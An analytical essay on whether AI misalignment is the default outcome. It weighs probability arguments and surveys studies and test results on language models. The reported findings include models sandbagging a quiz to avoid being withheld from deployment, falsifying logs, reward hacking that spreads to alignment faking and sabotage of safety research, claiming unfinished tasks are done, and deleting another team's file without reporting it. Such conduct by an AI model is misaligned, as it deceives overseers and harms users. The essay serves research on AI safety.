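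It can be consistent to treat a model's bad behaviour as strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. Suppose that each new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident if the theory is right and a 1% chance if it is wrong. An incident then favours the theory by 10 to 1, while a model that causes none favours the critics by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. But good behaviour is still some evidence against the theory. If 20 models caused no incidents and each was independent evidence, a 50% prior on the theory would fall to 13%. The real fall should be smaller because companies train their models in similar ways.

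The cookie comparison is misleading for a different reason. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have long experience with colleagues, almost none of whom were poisoners, but nobody has similar experience with superintelligent AI.

Researchers can also test the claim in parts. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* lists steps that most versions share: the AI pursues goals, its goals differ from what people wanted, it hides them during training, it acts on them once in use, and the results are disastrous. Researchers can look for the first three steps and mild forms of the fourth in existing models, but they can't test the last. If researchers kept failing to find the earlier steps as models grew more capable, the claim would become less likely, although its defenders could still say that those steps will appear later.

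Defenders of this argument who say misalignment will appear later should say in advance how much later. Otherwise, the two sides can end up arguing about what the original prediction was, as *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* shows. OpenAI's GPT-4 model, released in 2023, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. This counts against the idea that human values are too complicated to specify to a machine. Defenders can answer that the hard part was always making an AI care about those values, which GPT-4's judgement does not settle.

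### Misalignment as one factor among several

Even if misalignment is the default, several other things must go wrong before it destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which people could survive. AI might never become powerful enough, humanity might ban further research, powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that does. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. One of their sample estimates represents someone who is relatively hopeful about alignment:

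| What could save humanity | Chance that it works if those above failed | Chance that it fails | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| A ban | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

The final figure would double to 43.2% if this person became certain that alignment would fail, and fall to 4.3% if they raised alignment's chance of success to 90%. "AI will be misaligned" and "AI will destroy humanity" are therefore very different claims, even for someone who has little hope of a ban. The alignment row also counts success by any means, including research that has not begun, so an estimate of misalignment *by default* cannot be used there without adjustment.

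The four chances are invented for illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on them. If every chance is 90%, the risk is 1 in 10,000, and if every chance is 10%, the risk is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who considers the risk negligible must be extremely confident in at least some of the four.

Yudkowsky has criticised estimates of this kind, which divide an event into many stages and multiply the chances, as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles, and so about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprising result doesn't discredit the method, the method does invite two errors.

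People who multiply the probabilities of several stages often forget that the stages are connected. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of working if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of working overall, and multiplying the four chances of failure gives a risk of 6.25%. The true risk is the average of 0.01% (if control is easy) and 65.61% (if it is hard), which is about 33%. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this error because their formula uses the chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones failed. In this example, that chance is 50% for the first safeguard but only 18% for the second, because the first failure is strong evidence that AI is hard to control. Few people would adjust that much by intuition.

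The choice of stages can also raise or lower the estimate. A sceptic can list everything that must go wrong for humanity to be destroyed, and a pessimist can list everything that must go right for it to survive. If each lists four steps and gives each step a 50% chance, the sceptic gets a 6% chance of destruction and the pessimist gets 94%. Anyone making such an estimate should try it both ways and find out why the answers differ.

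### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues list ways humanity could survive partly to shift the burden of proof. When people describe how AI could destroy humanity, sceptics can simply call the story speculative. If sceptics have to explain how humanity survives, their own stories may be just as speculative. A ban would need rival countries to cooperate. Alignment would have to hold even though companies want AI that helps them against competitors and AI may compete with people for resources. Oversight would need to be nearly perfect for a very long time.

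Barnett and colleagues instead expect AI to become much safer the way cars, aircraft and electricity did, with engineers finding and fixing faults, unless someone produces specific evidence that AI is different. They think AI will pass through a long middle period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over, which would leave time for corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a long middle period doesn't help if the final step still has to work the first time.

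Neither side can establish how likely a catastrophe is by giving the other the burden of proof. If a sceptic can't describe in detail how humanity will survive, that is only weak evidence that it won't. In 1968, few people could have described how India would feed itself, but it did. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which also makes survival harder to defend. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years, but only about 3% over 30. A sceptic who has the next few decades in mind could accept the 95% figure and still reject any claim of imminent catastrophe.

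The burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for decisions. Drug regulators require a company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even if they think it probably is, because a mistake could do great harm. Someone can believe that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe while giving misalignment a probability of only 5%. Believing that AI will probably be safe is therefore not enough to show that companies should be free to build it without such proof.

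### Past cases that might be comparable

Pessimists cite evolution more than any other past case. It selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and pursue many other aims. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* records a debate over whether this counts as a failure. One side points out that humans have been far more successful than a typical great ape. The other replies that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Both claims are true, so the answer depends on whether evolution's "goal" was for humans to flourish as a species or for each person to have as many descendants as possible.

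Barnett and colleagues doubt that evolution is comparable to AI training. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. S.K. objects that people raised to disapprove of sex outside marriage often have it anyway. Byrnes, who agrees that alignment is hard, lists the evolution analogy in *Foom & Doom 2* as one of three reasons he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

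Human upbringing provides billions of cases, and most people absorb much of what their parents and society teach them. But children already have human instincts, and hardly any of them gain the power to ignore everyone else. The record of rulers who did gain such power is much less reassuring, though they too were human, and other people could eventually overthrow or outlive them.

Cars and aircraft that became safer also form a large class, but engineers improved them by learning from crashes that killed some people and left others alive to investigate. These cases are a fair guide to AI whose failures people can survive and study. Applying them to AI that could disable its overseers in its first serious failure assumes that people would be able to learn from that failure, which is the point in dispute.

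That leaves evolution as the only case in which a process of trial and selection produced a general intelligence. A single case is enough to show that such a process can produce goals that differ from what it selected for, but it provides very little evidence of how often this happens. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating a rate from few cases is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of cases, then divide the first by the second. The estimated chance of misalignment is then (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds, if evolution counts as a failure, and one-third if it counts as a success.

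## What the behaviour of AI models shows about the default

Evolution is a single case, but researchers can run thousands of tests on existing AI models. However, companies train these models to be safe before releasing them, so a released model's good behaviour is weak evidence about what would happen without that training. Similarly, the fact that computers kept working in January 2000 was weak evidence about what would have happened if their software had not been repaired.

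A language model first learns to imitate human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Some of this later training builds skills such as coding, and some teaches the model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. The ideal untreated case would be a model that had all of this training except the part meant to make it safe.

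### Models before or without safety training

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya came close to this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI. They tested a copy of the reasoning model o3 that the company had saved before any safety training, and compared it with the released version:

- In one test, the model has to log readings that break a required limit, and faces penalties if it logs them honestly. The earlier copy misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and the released model in 0.7%.
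- In another, the model learns that a high score on a quiz will stop its developers from deploying it. The earlier copy deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs and the released model in 10.8%.

The fall from 95.2% to 0.7% is weaker support for a default claim than it looks, because the instructions in that test push the model hard towards a goal that honest logs would hinder. The quiz has no such push, and the earlier copy rarely misbehaved there. It also showed no sign of a hostile character in its reasoning or when asked about its goals. Training for capability alone had produced a model that readily misbehaved under pressure but had no hostile aims that these tests could detect.

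In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used copies from o3's training to study why a model behaves as it does. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one version's documents, automatic graders rewarded a compact way of writing loops in code, while someone else, such as the user, preferred the ordinary way. In the other version's documents, these preferences were reversed. If 80% of the first version's programs used the compact form and 30% of the second's did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

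The gap tended to grow during o3's training. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This supports one step in Cotra's argument, that training favours whatever earns the most reward. However, the evidence on o3 comes from a single training run.

A model's behaviour before safety training also depends on the text it was trained on. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents in which AIs behave well lowered it to 9%. Adding documents in which AIs behave badly raised it to 51%. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 45% is not evidence of a strong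 leaning towards misalignment. The differences between the models are more informative, and they partly persisted after later training. After the same safety training, and when prompted to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

Public warnings about AI could therefore be partly self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, since companies train models on them. But the effect of adding such text seems modest. The model trained on more text about bad AIs did no worse than the ordinary model on scenarios that the added documents did not cover.

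Developers train "helpful-only" models to comply with any request, including harmful ones. This training is itself an intervention, and developers often apply it to a model that has already had safety training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that one helpful-only model, Jinx, suggested crimes to users and wished for world domination, while a helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often. Such models show what can happen when someone removes safety training, which may differ from what happens if nobody provides it.

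### Models that learned bad habits

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws that the user had not asked for. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. The apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the flaws.

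The effect is real but less general than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also tended to appear after a model had learned the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

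The rates are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on the questions and on the AI that scores the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

Betley's experiment does not show what ordinary training produces, because developers do not normally teach a model to sabotage its users. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that was closer to ordinary training. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme in which those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to be aligned and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on the code for a safety study, it tried to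 sabotage the work 12% of the time. It had not been trained to do any of these things. The hints and the choice of vulnerable tasks made cheating more likely than in normal training, but developers do sometimes reward cheating by accident.

### How well simple mitigations worked

Anthropic's team first tried ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. Other measures worked better, including preventing the cheating and more varied safety training. The most surprising was "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but other misalignment fell by 75–90%, presumably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad AI.

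Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. Cheating again led to broader misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced it to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. However, they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried a different fix, training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as useful and acceptable. By every check they made, the model had accepted this view. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. The fix had made misalignment worse, and the team would not have known this if they had only asked the model about its beliefs.

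Mitigations can also hide misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 25% when asked to format its answers like code. Similar prompts still triggered misalignment after inoculation prompting. Training on the models' own answers or including written reasoning, as Anthropic probably does, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

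These experiments are evidence that careless training produces misaligned models. They are weaker evidence that misalignment is hard to prevent, since several easy measures removed most of the misalignment that standard tests could detect. It is uncertain how much remains that those tests cannot detect.

### Two readings of current models

Shortly after Anthropic's study, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that existing methods will probably be enough to align AI, though he was not fully convinced. He had expected reinforcement learning to produce far more cheating than it did, and he thought models cheated less with each new release. He also argued that models mostly deceive when their instructions hint that they should. In one test, a model acting as a trader makes an illegal insider trade after its managers stress how much they depend on it.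 Models almost never misbehaved in such tests when researchers clearly told them not to.

If he is right, cheating should keep falling as models improve, clear instructions should prevent most of what remains, and each generation of models should be able to help supervise the next.

He added that a model will admit to cheating if someone asks. Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) count against this. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11–14% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9%.

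*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, gives a much less favourable account. It draws mainly on its author's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often skipped the difficult parts of large tasks and then claimed to have finished. In one case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, saw it fail and reported that the job was done. On some very hard tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. The models seem to have learned to make their work look successful, probably because graders rewarded work that looked good. The author does not think they have coherent hostile goals, and acknowledges using them for unusually hard tasks, so most users would see less of this behaviour.

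The post gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, and about 45% that they will almost disappear. But it predicts that they will persist on work that is so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

Both readings therefore allow for rapid improvement on tasks that people can check. Suppose an optimist would have given a 90% chance of a large improvement by April 2027, compared with Redwood's 70%. A reader who thought the two readings equally likely would then put the optimistic one at only 56% after seeing a large improvement, and at 25% after seeing none. Results on hard-to-check work, such as judging whether a plan to control more capable AI would succeed, would distinguish the readings better, but researchers have no reliable way to score such work.

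### Cheating rates across 20 models

A newer comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

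| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models had some safety work, and nobody outside the companies knows how much went into each one, so the results don't show how companies that work hard on safety compare with companies that don't. Google DeepMind made both the model with 8.0% and the one with 62.8%, so results can differ nearly as much within one company as between companies.

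The models also differ in ability, and a model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. Suppose two models each cheat on half of the tasks they can't finish honestly. If those tasks make up 80% of the total for one model and 4% for the other, the models will cheat on 40% and 2% of all tasks, even though they are equally willing to cheat. A developer may also have reduced cheating to please customers, without reducing other kinds of misalignment. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model could also get an excellent score by behaving well only because it expects a grader to reward honesty.

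Some of the most capable models rarely cheat on these tasks, so current training methods do not inevitably produce frequent cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including for alignment, as well as on its capability. Gray Swan would need to test otherwise identical models with and without safety training to isolate its effect.

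### How much of the developers' response to include

Someone who wants to use these results has to decide how much of what developers do about misbehaviour belongs in the baseline:

| Baseline | What developers do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No-response | Train for capability and ignore misbehaviour | o3 before safety training; cheating models without mitigations |
| Current-policy | Keep today's safety methods and add none | Released models |
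| Expected-response | Also adopt the methods they would probably develop anyway | Trends between releases; research on new methods |

Inoculation prompting only requires adding a line of text, and Anthropic already uses it, so even a baseline that assumes current policy should include it for that company. Developers' next steps are harder to judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If such work becomes cheap, companies will probably do a lot of it without outside pressure.

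However, the agents needed a score in order to improve, so the result is a weaker reason to expect progress on failures that nobody can measure. Redwood Research argues that companies will have to fix some of the overselling and cheating because they want AI that does good research on making AI more capable. But they might do this by collecting better training data for that research alone, which would do little for safety questions that are harder to check. A baseline can therefore include rapid progress on visible faults without assuming the same progress on less visible ones.

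A voluntary response can also be real but barely change the forecast. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of a six-week delay. The baseline should include the delay because it is already happening, but its value depends mainly on what Anthropic achieves in the extra time.

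### From present models to far more capable ones

People disagree about how much present models reveal about AI that could overpower humanity. A common objection to the optimistic reading is that models behave well only because they cannot yet take over. Garriga-Alonso replies that they also cannot hide their plans. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and he argues that researchers would have seen plans for a takeover in those thoughts.

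This reply assumes that the written reasoning is reasonably complete, which is uncertain. In the o3 test with the logs, the model wrote about grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs before safety training and in 2.7% of runs in the released version. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

The inference from today's faults to catastrophe is just as disputed. Redwood Research describes two ways these faults could lead to catastrophe. If companies train models on real projects that last for months, the models could learn to tamper with results without being discovered, and eventually to protect their rewards by taking control. Alternatively, people might hand safety research to an AI whose work looks good but is wrong, then rely on that work to build a dangerous successor. This could happen even if the first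 AI did not seek power.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Scheming AIs* and now works at Anthropic, questioned a different inference in a December 2025 talk, speaking for himself only. He accepts that AI may have strange motives and will probably behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations, but argues that it doesn't follow that it will do so in the situations that matter most, or that its odd behaviour will involve seeking power. For instance, image-recognition software can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable on ordinary pictures. His objection is strong against arguments that treat any flaw in an AI's motives as fatal, but weaker against Redwood's second route, where the flaw already appears in the kind of work that people would hand over to AI.

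Trends across models are also inconclusive. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to the effect that Betley discovered (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), and that only models with more than about 200 billion parameters showed it consistently. Extending this trend suggests that future models will be harder to keep aligned. But some of the most capable models cheat least in Gray Swan's tests. Both patterns could be real, because larger models may be easier to corrupt while their developers also get better at training them. To extrapolate, one has to forecast whether models will become easier to corrupt faster than training improves, and 13 models and one set of test results are little evidence for such a forecast.

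### Updating on good and bad results

Carlsmith also complained that some people treat every alignment failure as important evidence and learn nothing from successes. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and behaved strangely towards users in 2023. If that made people more worried, he argued, they should have become less worried when later chatbots did not behave that way.

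Probability theory supports him. Before a test, a person's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose someone gives misalignment a 50% chance and thinks a new model has a 30% chance of doing badly on a test. If a bad result would raise their estimate to 70%, a good result must lower it to about 41%, because 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 41% ≈ 50%.

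Optimists can break this rule too. Garriga-Alonso says the insider-trading result occurred because the managers seemed to want the trade. That may be right, but if an optimist always blames bad results on the instructions, good results must be weak evidence too.

Someone who updates correctly on the results they see can still reach a wrong conclusion if others chose which results to show them. Researchers look for failures and report the most striking ones, as Betley's eight selected questions illustrate. Companies have the opposite incentive. A Redwood Research writer says that Anthropic's published assessments of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave a better impression of the models than the writer's own experience did. Tests are more trustworthy when the testers choose the questions beforehand and publish every result, as Gray Swan says it does.
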